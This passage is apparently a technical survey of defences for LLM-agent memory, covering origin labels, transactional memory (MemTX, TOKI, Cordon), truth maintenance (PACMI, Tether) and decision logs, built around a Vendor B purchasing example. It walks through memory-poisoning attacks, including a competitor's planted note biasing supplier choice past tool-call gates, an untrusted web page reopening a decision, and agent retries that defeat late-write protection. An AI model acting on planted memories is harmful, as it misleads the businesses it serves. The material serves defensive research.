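Suppose a competitor plants a note that says Vendor B has lost its safety certificate. The agent relies on the note and orders from Vendor C. TMA-NM checks the value Vendor C, finds no untrusted entry that mentions it, and allows the order at step 3. PPMF looks for memories that match the order's arguments, so it misses the note about Vendor B. If the agent puts off ordering, it makes no tool call, so neither gate runs. A check on the order's details cannot show whether the note "pushes" the agent towards Vendor C, because that depends on the model's reasoning.

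A rule about the whole run can catch some omissions. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, and so has no natural way to require that something eventually take place. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the agent's plan into a finite set of states and checks it against such requirements before the first tool call. Their example is a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. In their notation, a company could require

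$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{place\_order}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{check\_all\_suppliers}]$$

which means that on every path through the plan, the agent places no order until it has checked all suppliers. This guarantees that the agent looks at Vendor B's current record. It can't guarantee that the agent weighs the record fairly after reading the planted note.

PerMIT goes further, because reasoning integrity covers refusals and delays as well as orders. While the planted note stays hidden, it cannot bias the agent against Vendor B unless it changes what a reviewer sees or decides. Once a reviewer releases it for reading, it can influence every later choice, and even a careful reviewer might well release a warning about a lost certificate.

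Like omissions, advice can bypass the gates because there may be no consequential tool call to check, as when the purchasing agent only recommends a supplier and a manager places the order. Louck says that TMA-NM mitigates biased answers but does not eliminate them. It shows where an untrusted memory came from but still lets it influence the answer, and such bias remained high under every defence in the benchmark. The same manager may also be the person who approves an untrusted value at step 6, and would then base that approval on the biased advice.

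## MemTX: treating a memory write as a database transaction

Origin labels could not expose the error in R1, because R1 came from a source the company trusts. In *MemTX* (July 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues argue that recording an observation and committing to it as a belief are separate events, which most memory systems treat as one. Their design separates them by treating a memory write as a database transaction, and tracks how far an entry has progressed from a note to something the agent may act on.

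### Transactions, snapshots and rollback

A typical transaction is a bank transfer that takes 100 euros from one account and adds them to another. If the program crashes between the two changes, the database undoes the first, which is called rollback. If both succeed, the transaction commits, and only then can other users see the result.

Isolation determines which of a transaction's changes are visible to other transactions running at the same time. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as it was when the transaction began. If two concurrent transactions change the same item, the first to commit succeeds and the database aborts the other.

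This arrangement works less well for agents because a model may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading the data and acting on it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first one books the wrong day. Snapshot isolation alone doesn't prevent this, because the booking agent only read the date and the two agents never changed the same item. Before the booking agent commits, the system also has to check that nothing the agent read has changed.

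Khan found that adding such a check used about 8% more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking the data while the model worked used more tokens than the check did, up to 1.6 times the baseline with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The eight states of a record

In MemTX's running example, a customer support agent looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. If the lookup was wrong and the agent has already summarised it into a customer profile, the profile can keep justifying refunds after someone corrects the source. MemTX therefore gives every record one of eight states:

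| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RAW | An observation the agent has not yet put into a transaction |
| TENTATIVE | A draft in an open transaction |
| VALIDATED | A draft that has passed the checks but is not yet committed |
| COMMITTED | An accepted belief |
| ACTION-SAFE | A belief committed in a transaction intended for outside actions |
| QUARANTINED | A record that failed a check or lost its basis, and may be validated again |
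| SUPERSEDED | A record that lost a conflict to a newer value |
| REVOKED | A record withdrawn permanently |

*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate stores for confirmed facts, claims awaiting verification, and a history of replaced and rejected claims.

Besides its state, a MemTX record has an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "order 841, refund status, eligible". It also lists its source, the source's authority, the writer's confidence, when the value is valid, who may read it, and the records it was derived from. Each transaction has one of four risk tiers, and the tier determines which states the agent can read. The developer's configuration sets the tier, so a compromised agent can't choose a lower one.

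### Four checks before a record commits

When the agent asks to commit, the software checks each draft in this order:

1. Evidence: the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6. The software waives this if the source's authority is at least 0.9, as it is for user input, system input and highly trusted tools.
2. Validity: the record's validity period must include the current time.
3. Conflict: the software looks for other values of the same attribute of the same entity.
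4. Dependencies: no record from which the draft descends may be awaiting revocation.

The conflict check first lets values coexist if they cover periods that don't overlap. It then aborts the draft as a late write if a rival value committed after the transaction took its snapshot, however much authority the draft's source has. Otherwise, a draft from a higher authority supersedes the old record, and the software aborts one from a lower authority. If two different sources have equal authority, the draft goes into quarantine for the user to review. The check also blocks drafts derived from revoked records and drafts that would expose private material to a wider group.

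In Li and colleagues' own tests, most of the benefit came from the conflict check. Removing its adjudication of contradictions lowered task success by about 11 percentage points. Removing any of the other three checks left task success unchanged in scripted runs without a model, and removing the dependency check changed at most one case with live models. The dependency check partly duplicates the conflict check, which already catches a revoked parent. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 let every record through without changing any safety result, so the tests do little to show whether 0.6 is a good threshold or whether a model's stated confidence is useful evidence.

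### The action gate and repair after a retraction

Developers divide the agent's tools into reversible and irreversible ones, and the gate checks only calls to the irreversible ones, such as refunds and emails. At every risk tier, it blocks the call while any draft outside the transaction's snapshot is still open, including the agent's own. At the highest tier, the snapshot must also contain at least one ACTION-SAFE record, but that record can be unrelated to the action.

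Under these rules, the gate would hold Khan's flight booking while the new date was still a draft. Once the new date was committed, the gate would let the booking through, even if the agent had read only the old date. The rule against late writes wouldn't prevent this because it applies to memory records, not tool calls.

Repair starts when a transaction aborts or someone revokes a committed record. The software follows the derivation links to everything that descends from the withdrawn record and treats each item according to its type:

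- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
- For a reversible tool action, it logs that someone must compensate for it. It logs an irreversible one as a leaked effect.

If the belief about the refund turns out to be wrong, MemTX quarantines the customer profile and logs any refund already paid as leaked, but it doesn't recover the money.

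MemTX can repair a derived memory only if the derivation was recorded. It depends on the agent to declare what it used, whereas MemLineage can treat everything in the context window as a parent. If the agent copies a fact into a summary without naming the source, revoking that source later does not affect the summary.

### TOKI: settling contradictions when writing

MemTX's conflict check applies one fixed procedure, whereas *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) formalises four rules that memory systems already use and specifies the isolation each one needs. A conflict arises, for example, when the store records that Alice takes penicillin and a new entry records that she takes amoxicillin.

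| Rule | Which entry wins | Isolation it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Amoxicillin, because it is newer | The transaction reads only committed data |
| Weigh the evidence | The entry with the higher confidence | Snapshot isolation |
| Wait for confirmation | The one a clinician confirms | Committed data, plus a logged reply |
| Apply a policy | The one the hospital's drug policy selects | Transactions on the policy table behave as if they ran one after another |

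TOKI keeps the losing entry's provenance in an audit row, along with the rule applied and the time, whichever rule that is. An auditor could then see that a newer entry had replaced the one about penicillin, and why.

Many systems use a language model to judge which entry should win, and it may judge differently if asked again. If it picks a given entry with probability $p$, two independent calls disagree with probability

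$$2p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$, that is 32% of the time. TOKI saves the first verdict in a log and reuses it whenever the same question comes up with the same prompt, model version and settings. In Wang's test, the version with the log never changed its verdict in 245 pairs of consecutive trials, while five versions without it changed theirs in 17% to 20% of pairs on average. However, TOKI also reuses a wrong first verdict, and a new model version triggers a new verdict.

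Wang also reports that each of six existing memory systems permits at least one of three failures: changed verdicts, corruption from simultaneous updates, and the loss of overwritten facts. Wang lists Graphiti as losing overwritten facts, which seems to contradict Murshed's finding that it keeps old edges and marks them as invalid. Wang seems to count overwritten facts as preserved only if the system keeps a separate audit row. TOKI showed no clear advantage over other memory systems in a small comparison of answer accuracy, and Wang claims none.

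*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a different system with a similar name, decides what to store without using the judge. It accepts a value only if all the value's words appear, in the same order, in the passage cited for it. In a test, it accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones. This rule suits facts better than decisions. It would accept "4 late orders" if R1 used those words, but it would reject "do not order from Vendor B" with R1 as evidence, because a delivery report contains no such instruction. When accepted values conflict, the newest takes precedence, which would favour the web page over the agent's earlier decision if both were in the store.

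### Cordon: holding back the effects of tools

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies transactions to an agent's tool use. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key. Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the whole chain of steps and either releases everything or discards it.

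An unprotected agent caused the forbidden effect in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues built. Defences modelled on existing types prevented it in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. In a separate test of failed tasks, rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git left a median of 73 differences.

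Cordon cannot roll back an email that has left the outbox, so it can only record it for an audit or later compensation. Cordon would also hold an order to Vendor C in the outbox, but none of its nine conditions for committing requires the reason for an action to still be current. The exclusion of Vendor B could therefore still influence the order after R2 had corrected the delivery figure.

### How MemTX performed

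Li and colleagues found no existing benchmark that covered these failures, so they built one. It has 90 cases, 60 of them traps and 30 controls in which the agent should complete a legitimate task. The traps cover six problems: wrong tool results, late writes, reads of unfinished drafts, contradictions, leaks of private material, and incomplete repair after a retraction. A harder set of 56 cases, with 40 traps and 16 controls, combines several problems in one case.

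The MemTX paper compares MemTX with eight baselines on five models. Five of the baselines are the paper's own reimplementations of published systems, including TOKI, Cordon and Khan's design. The other three each add one MemTX feature to one of those systems. The most successful baseline on the main set was Cordon with MemTX's cascading revocation. The table shows the share of cases each system completed correctly.

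| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Cordon with revocation, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Cordon with revocation, 56 harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.518 | 0.393 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0.911 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.768 |

In the main result on GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX completed 68 cases and the baseline completed 70, a statistical tie. MemTX did much worse with GPT-5.5 than with the far smaller Qwen3-8B, so a more capable model does not necessarily make the protocol work better.

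Another test replayed the beliefs that each system had committed in 24 refund episodes, and counted irreversible actions based on a wrong value as harm. MemTX caused none with any of the five models. Cordon with revocation caused harm in 17% to 25% of episodes, and TOKI in 25% to 50%. The comparison somewhat favours MemTX, because its designers chose the failures and wrote most of the rival implementations. TOKI, for instance, is not designed to manage permissions or repair derived records. The results show that MemTX's parts work together on the problems they were designed for, but not how often those problems arise in practice.

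The main live-model runs also used only the weaker form of the gate, because the test stores had not built up ACTION-SAFE records. Li and colleagues tested the stricter form separately by putting every transaction in the highest tier. The four stronger models scored within one case of their usual results when the stores had mature records. With new stores, every model completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because the strict tier hid records the agent needed for legitimate work.

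Two kinds of trap caused failures in more than one system. In the first, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed every such case with every model. The GPT-5.5 runs revealed the underlying weakness, because the model left out the source and the software had no link to check.

In the second, MemTX correctly aborted a late write, but the agent retried in a new transaction. The new snapshot already contained the rival value, so the write no longer counted as late and authority decided the outcome. With three of the five models, retrying this way defeated the protection against late writes in every system. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a stricter commit rule that requires each change to specify the exact version of the state it replaces. That would stop the first attempt, but an agent that retried could specify the new version.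 He and Yu acknowledge that a policy may still approve a false memory.

### What checking 5.5 million states proves

Li and colleagues also ran the MemTX software through every state it could reach with at most four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. To keep the number of states manageable, they included only two of the four risk tiers and two of the six record types. They checked 5,530,160 states and found no violation of the gate's rule or of the rule that repair must reach every recorded descendant. They also ran 10,000 random sequences with all the tiers and types. The verification had earlier exposed an error in which an aborted transaction left some descendants unrepaired, and they kept that case as a permanent test.

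This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules in small cases, but unlike a general proof, it doesn't cover longer histories or larger stores. It also doesn't test the records themselves, so it can't show that a committed belief is true, that the agent declared all its sources, or that an ACTION-SAFE record is relevant to the action it helps to permit.

### When R2 replaces R1

In session 1, the purchasing agent would store two records, and both would commit. One gives Vendor B's late-delivery rate as 4 in 10, with R1 as the source. The other is the exclusion, with the delivery rate as its declared parent.

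Whether the web page note in session 2 commits depends on how the agent files it. If the agent files it under "Vendor B, purchasing status", like the exclusion, the two conflict and the note aborts because an outside page has less authority. If the agent files it under "Vendor B, approval" instead, MemTX detects no conflict, and the note commits as long as the agent is at least 60% confident in it.

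In session 3, R2's figure of 1 in 10 conflicts with R1's figure for the same attribute and period. If the company gives corrections more authority than original reports, R2 supersedes R1. If the two reports count as different sources with equal authority, MemTX quarantines R2 until a user reviews it, and the wrong figure remains in force until then.

If R2 wins, the old delivery rate becomes SUPERSEDED, but the exclusion that depends on it stays COMMITTED. Li and colleagues list only aborted transactions and revocations as events that start a repair, not supersession. Their invariant, that no committed record may have a revoked ancestor, still holds because nobody has revoked R1's figure. Under the published rules, the agent would find the exclusion stored as an accepted belief in session 4 and could order from Vendor C because of it. The gate would allow the order because no draft is open.

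The derivation link is correct throughout, but *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) explains that such a link records only a historical fact, and which source is current can change.

Revoking R1's figure by hand would trigger the repair, and it would be justified because the figure was never right. Revoking Vendor C's March price of 40 euros would be wrong, because that price was accurate until the June list replaced it. Revocation can also remove too much. MemTX's repair rule covers every descendant of a withdrawn record, so it would revoke the exclusion even if that rested on a safety complaint as well as on late deliveries. PACMI and Tether are built around these dependencies between a conclusion and its reasons.

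R2 could also prove wrong. The design in *MoM* keeps displaced values and restores them when someone retracts the replacement, so the figure from R1 would return. That corrects the stored figure, but an agent that had reopened the exclusion because of R2 would have to reconsider it again.

An agent can also reread the current reports each time rather than maintain its earlier conclusions from them. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared the two approaches on intensive-care records with two small models. On short records, every memory system used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the records, even though repairing only the affected entries took 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding the whole memory. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer total tokens than rereading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times. Rereading only the sources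 relevant to the task still used the fewest tokens.

After one medication record changed, each model gave the new value for all 13 patients with rereading, but for only 8 or 9 with repaired memory. The new value was always in the memory prompt, so the models' misses came from failing to use it. Chu found no significant difference between the two methods on the stricter measure, which also required every other medication to be right.

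Rereading one short report in session 4 would give the agent Vendor B's correct delivery rate. The report would not include the fact that the company had stopped ordering from Vendor B, so the agent would still need the session 1 decision and its link to the delivery rate to know which choice to reconsider.

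## PACMI and Tether: withdrawing memories when their reasons fail

When R2 corrects the delivery figure, something has to find every conclusion that rested on the old one. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system addressed this problem by storing the justification of each belief, meaning the other beliefs it rests on, and withdrawing a belief once no justification for it holds. PACMI and Tether, both from 2026, apply the same idea to the memory of LLM agents. Yiqi Wang is the first author of both papers and a co-author of the MemTX paper, so the three designs don't come from independent groups.

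### Truth maintenance and minimal change

Suppose Vendor B's exclusion, $X$, has two independent supports. One combines the finding that 4 of 10 orders arrived late ($L$) with a company policy of excluding any supplier that delivers more than 2 orders in 10 late ($P$). The other is an open safety complaint ($S$). A truth maintenance system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds completely, and "out" otherwise:

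$$X = (L \wedge P) \vee S$$

R2 takes $L$ out, so the first justification fails. The exclusion stays in because of the complaint. If the company later closes the complaint, $S$ goes out and $X$ follows. "Out" means only that the system has no reason left to believe $X$, not that it believes the opposite.

de Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, added the tracking of whole sets of assumptions. Each conclusion carries a label that lists the smallest sets sufficient to establish it, here $\{L, P\}$ and $\{S\}$. When $L$ fails, the system disregards every set that contains it, and $\{S\}$ remains. Because the labels cover all the alternatives at once, the system can also work out what would follow from R1 and what would follow from R2 without committing to either.

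The AGM theory of 1985 approaches belief change from the logical side. Its name comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and its guiding principle is minimal change: an agent that accepts new information should give up as little as possible of what it believed before. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, set out its central identity, which builds revision from two simpler operations:

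$$K * \alpha = (K - \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

$K$ is the set of everything the agent believes, including all logical consequences. To accept $\alpha$, "1 order in 10 was late", the agent first removes whatever implies that $\alpha$ is false, then adds $\alpha$ and its consequences. There are often several ways to remove a belief. If the company learned that Vendor B should never have been excluded, it could give up the delivery figure, the policy or the inference from them, and the theory needs a separate ranking of beliefs to determine which.

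Minimal change is a poor guide for Vendor B. The exclusion doesn't contradict the new delivery rate, so an agent can satisfy the AGM postulates and keep the exclusion after its original reason is gone. Almeida and Casals report the underlying criticism, that AGM treats derived and basic beliefs alike and cannot record where a belief came from. AGM also requires the agent to accept all new information, including the web page's claim about Vendor B. Later variants let the agent reject information from a doubtful source.

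### PACMI: labels for outdated memories

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for memories in natural language. In one of their examples, a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The new address replaces the old one, but the agent has also saved restaurant tips and commuting assumptions that depended on the user living in Sydney. No later message will contradict those directly.

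PACMI keeps memories in a graph with two types of dependency. A *supports* edge leads from a memory to a claim it backs, and a *used-by* edge leads from a claim to a decision that relied on it. New evidence then goes through four steps:

1. The software ranks the stored memories by meaning, shared words and matching attributes, and keeps up to six.
2. A language model labels the relation between the evidence and each memory as duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible because it concerns a different time, or unrelated.
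3. Fixed rules correct these labels. Only an update or a contradiction can replace a memory directly, and the rules exempt any memory that rests on another one.
4. The software marks each replaced memory as superseded and follows the edges outward. A memory at the end of a *supports* edge becomes "needs verification", and one at the end of a *used-by* edge becomes "historical only".

The language model classifies how two sentences relate, and the rules then update the state of every memory that depends on the result. These states affect retrieval. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to the ranking score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. For a question about the past, it ranks superseded and historical entries higher. It never deletes the text of these older entries, because "Sydney" is still the right answer to "Where did I live before?"

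Before the agent answers, a second model call checks whether the question is based on an outdated fact. If it is, the software adds both the old fact and the current one to the prompt.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases of their own, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. The table shows the share of correct answers for each type of question.

| Method | Current state | Outdated premise in the question | Past state |
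|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Similarity search that favours recent entries | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| A model rewrites outdated entries | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Design modelled on CUPMem, which replaces old values | 0.97 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Design modelled on A-MEM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the A-MEM design. Rewriting did poorly on questions about the past, which supports the decision to keep withdrawn entries.

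The evidence for propagation along dependency edges is much weaker than the evidence for the premise check. Without the premise check, PACMI's errors on questions with an outdated premise rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Without propagation, its total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The store held six memories and five went into the prompt, so the prompt nearly always included the new evidence even without propagation. A larger store might show a clearer benefit, but nobody has tested that.

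The researchers also gave PACMI the correct edges, and every case had the same chain of three memories. PACMI's perfect score for finding the affected memories therefore shows that the software follows a given graph correctly, but not whether an agent could produce such a graph from its own notes. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the answers and graded them, which may have biased the scores.

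### Tether: reasons taken from the conversation

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the step that PACMI leaves out. Its agent publishes software and remembers which items have passed verification, because each new check takes time or money. In the paper's example, the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. All three pass in session 1. The user mentions in session 23 that the key has been revoked, then asks the agent in session 29 to publish grouse. A search for grouse returns its passing verdict and nothing about onyx. An agent with an ordinary memory published the library, although every record in its store had been true when it was written.

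A version $v$ passes at time $t$ only if it has no fault of its own and every version it rests on passes too:

$$\mathrm{pass}_t(v) = \mathrm{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u:\,v \to u} \mathrm{pass}_t(u)$$

Tether relies on the reasons for a verdict usually being in view when the agent reaches it. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related records, then updates the store. For each verdict, it lists the exact versions the verdict rests on in a field called `derived_from`. The model may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.

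At the start of a later request, ordinary software searches the whole store for failed support. It counts a version as bad if its own verdict is false or unsettled, or if a newer version of the same object appears in the store. Before its first tool call, the agent receives `null`, meaning unsettled, in place of any passing verdict that rests directly or indirectly on a bad version. The agent sees only that grouse v2 has no settled verdict, not the dependencies behind it, and runs a new check. Tether doesn't block the publication itself, so its protection depends on the agent responding to the missing verdict.

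Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged and repeats the calculation at every request. When the researchers saved the `null` permanently instead, the share of faulty items that the agent published because it missed an upstream failure rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. Later sessions read the saved value as something a user or tool had reported.

### What Tether's test measured

To test Tether, Wang, Wu and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. A language model plays the user and mentions failures as people do, sometimes only in passing. Every memory system receives the same histories. In the main test, the agent then had to decide on 2,903 items in 720 requests and was instructed to reuse what was already established in its memory.

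| Memory | Items published despite a failure in something they rest on | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tether's records without dependencies | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdrawal of all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The second and last rows use the same retrieval, prompts and record format, so the gap between them is good evidence that the dependencies caused it. A-Mem and Graphiti came fairly close on safety because the agent rechecked most items, which defeats the purpose of remembering the verdicts. Showing the agent more of its memory helped, but without dependencies it still published 25% of these items when both it and the writing model could see the entire store.

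Tether did slightly worse than its version without dependencies on items that had failed themselves, publishing 2.2% of them compared with 1.2%. All 11 of these errors followed a notice that the user had mentioned while asking for something else. The researchers didn't run MemTX, because its cascading repair needs declared dependencies and an explicit report of which record failed. It is therefore unknown whether declared or extracted dependencies work better.

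A smaller test used 24 real security advisories for Go libraries. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether published none of the affected items further down the chain, compared with 62% for the memory without dependencies. When the user only mentioned the affected version range in passing, both memories published two thirds of the directly affected versions. Tether still protected the items that depended on them, but only because of a rule that relied on the store already listing a newer version of each library. Without that rule, it published 54% of those items.

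### Missing and spurious dependencies

A missing dependency leaves an outdated conclusion standing, because the search for affected entries stops at the gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured this by deleting edges at random. With 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges gone, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the items with a failure further up the chain. If each edge is missing with probability $p$, a chain of $d$ edges has a gap with probability

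$$1-(1-p)^d$$

For $p = 0.1$, this is 10% for one step and 27% for three, so conclusions drawn from other conclusions are the most at risk.

Edges also go missing without anyone deleting them. In the main test, each dependency appeared in the same session as the verdict, and Tether recorded 99.8% of them. Tether recorded 84.0% when the dependency came up one verification session earlier and 65.8% when it came up two later. The share of unsafe publications rose to 9.4% and 22.1%, respectively. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share was 30% even when dependencies and verdicts appeared together. About half of those errors came from a missing edge and the rest from a failure the model had never written down.

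A spurious dependency has the opposite effect and causes a sound conclusion to be withdrawn. Adding false edges equal to 20% of the number of real ones doubled the checks on unaffected items, from 0.15 to 0.30 per item, but did not make publication less safe. Tether's rule about newer versions also causes unnecessary withdrawals, and a new check doesn't clear them because the verdict appears as unsettled at every later request as long as the newer version is on record.

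Spurious edges add little work in FALLOUT because a tool settles each question definitively for one unit of cost. No such tool exists for "Should we exclude Vendor B?", so each false alarm would take up an agent's or a manager's time. MemLineage records everything in the context as a parent. This coarse method suits the search for untrusted influence, but if it were used to decide which memories to withdraw, it would reopen decisions because of reports the agent had read but not relied on.

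Even a correct list of dependencies can be too simple. Tether requires everything on the list to hold, which suits a library that needs all its parts but not a conclusion with alternative reasons. If the list for Vendor B's exclusion contained both the delivery figure and the safety complaint, R2 would make the exclusion unsettled even though the complaint was still open. PACMI's rules would also downgrade it, whereas Doyle's system would keep it. Neither Tether nor PACMI tests a conclusion with alternative reasons.

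An alternative is to look for broken premises without relying on recorded links. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that rejoins a team after a break. One model pass lists the recent events that might affect each saved item, and another judges whether they do. On cases from the STALE benchmark in which no message declares the old memory false, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, compared with 30.0% for a reimplementation of MemTX. CUPMem, which updates the memory as events arrive, scored 80.6% on a subset where TRACE scored 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. Where the updates were explicit, TRACE brought no consistent gain.

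### Detecting a change and repairing the memory

Withdrawing a memory doesn't supply its replacement. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures withdrawal and replacement separately. Its benchmark simulates a year of a person's emails, meetings and tasks, from which an assistant derives values such as "my important contacts". The person defines these contacts as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. Both the definition and the records behind it can later change.

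For the values that ought to change, the share the assistant gets right is

$$\text{Update} = (1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

where $m$ is the share of changes it misses, $r$ the share of detected changes it repairs correctly, and $a$ the share of missed ones for which it happens to give the right value anyway. After a change of definition, a memory that noticed nothing ($m = 1$) gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected definition-based items. One that noticed almost every change and asked Qwen3.5-9B to derive the values again got 6.7% right. Detection was worth nothing because the repair failed. When a program applied the definition exactly, the memory that noticed the changes got every value right.

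That exact program's result is an upper limit, since the program uses the same rules as the benchmark's answer key. Programs written by Qwen3.5-9B achieved much of the same improvement. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repaired 91.8% of the values correctly when given every relevant record, using up to 44,357 tokens per value. When given only a selection of the records, it repaired 50.0% correctly.

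When a memory in the experiment watched only the groups of records the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the changes after ordinary revisions, mostly because new records had become relevant since the model derived the value. R2 could be such a record, because it is a new document that R1 doesn't mention. To catch it, the exclusion would have to depend on "all delivery reports about Vendor B" as well as on R1. Watching whole sources this way missed almost nothing in the benchmark, but it also triggered a new derivation for more than 99% of the values that hadn't changed.

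### Vendor B: an open question instead of a decision

Nobody has tested PACMI or Tether on a case like Vendor B, so this example applies their published rules. Suppose that in session 1 the agent saved three linked entries: R1's figure, the judgement that Vendor B is unreliable, and the decision not to order. In session 3, PACMI's model labels R2 as an update. PACMI then marks the old figure as superseded, the judgement as needing verification, and the decision as historical. The correction therefore reaches the decision, which it would not do under MemLineage or MemTX.

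Tether would need an adjustment because it withdraws only passing verdicts. If the store records that Vendor B failed, that verdict stays even when its reason no longer holds. This is a sensible precaution for releasing software, where wrongly blocking a release does less harm than wrongly allowing one, but for Vendor B it preserves the error that R2 should correct. A developer could instead store the positive statement "the exclusion of Vendor B is justified" and list R1 as its support. Tether would then mark that statement as unsettled, provided the writing model recorded R2 as a newer version of the same report.

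Neither design checks whether the source of new evidence is authorized to change the old figure. If an untrusted web page claimed that Vendor B delivers on time, PACMI's model could label the claim an update and reopen the decision. An attacker could therefore reopen a decision by undermining one of its premises, without planting an approval. Origin labels could prevent this by limiting which sources may replace a delivery figure.

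After R2 reopens the decision, session 4 begins without a valid decision about Vendor B. If company policy sets the limit at 2 late orders in 10, a program can determine that Vendor B, with 1 in 10, no longer meets the condition for exclusion. Someone or something still has to choose a supplier for the urgent order. PACMI leaves that choice to the model that handles the next request, and Tether leaves the verdict to a verification tool that the purchasing department doesn't have. The company has to specify whether the agent may lift an exclusion itself or must ask the purchasing manager.

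Whoever decides also has to save the result as a new entry. Otherwise the agent in session 5 finds the same withdrawn exclusion, has to decide again, and may choose differently from the same evidence. The new entry should list R2 and the policy limit as its reasons, record who approved the change, and state that it replaces the decision from session 1.

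## Decision records for coding agents and logs of how agents reached a result

In session 5, the agent needs a decision record, which states a choice, its reasons and its current status. Developers of coding agents have built stores for such records because source code shows what a team chose but rarely why. Such a store might lead the agent to a consistent decision next time, or it might only help someone explain an inconsistency afterwards.

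### How PROJECTMEM retires a decision

*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes an open-source tool that keeps a software project's history in an append-only plain-text log. Each line records an issue, an attempted fix, a confirmed fix, a decision or a note. In the paper's worked example, an agent decides to keep certain payment keys in Redis. A later decision moves them to Postgres and names the first decision in a field called `supersedes`. Both decisions stay in the log, but the summary that agents read at the start of a session omits superseded ones. A search still returns the old decision, marked as superseded.

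The program never infers that one decision replaces another. Whoever writes the new decision must supply the old one's identifier, and the program rejects identifiers that don't exist. A web page that contradicts the exclusion of Vendor B therefore wouldn't remove it by itself, although it could in Mem0. But the log doesn't record who wrote an event, so an agent that believed the web page could retire the exclusion.

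If a new decision reverses an earlier one without referring to it, both remain in force. Malo and Qiu examined six months of their own logs from 27 projects. While the reference field existed but the agents' instructions didn't mention it, only 9 of 390 decisions had a reference, and 8 of those came from a single session. A user complained that the summaries contained contradictory decisions with no sign of which was current. After the instructions explained the field, 4 of 119 decisions did. Nobody knows how many of these decisions reversed an earlier one, so the figures aren't failure rates. In two scripted trials after the change, agents told to switch programming languages recorded the replacement correctly.

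PROJECTMEM also has a check that agents are supposed to run before they edit a file. It lists recent failed attempts on that file, open issues, the latest decision about it, and memories that may be outdated because the file has changed. The check is advisory and doesn't compare the planned edit with the failed ones. Of 427 issues that ended in a fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt first, so there were often earlier failures to warn about. Malo and Qiu did not measure whether the warnings prevented repeated failures.

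### Vendor B as a decision record

*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (Adam, 2026) describes MOOSEDev, which stores decisions, constraints, lessons and reasons as separate records in a knowledge graph. An ontology, a formal list of permitted types and relations, determines how the records can link to one another. A developer can then ask for all accepted decisions that have no recorded reason.

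Both tools are for software projects, but most of their fields would suit a purchasing decision. Suppose the purchasing manager lifts the exclusion in session 4:

| Field | In PROJECTMEM's form | In MOOSEDev's form |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Decision | Decision |
| Choice | "Lift the exclusion of Vendor B" | "Lift the exclusion of Vendor B" |
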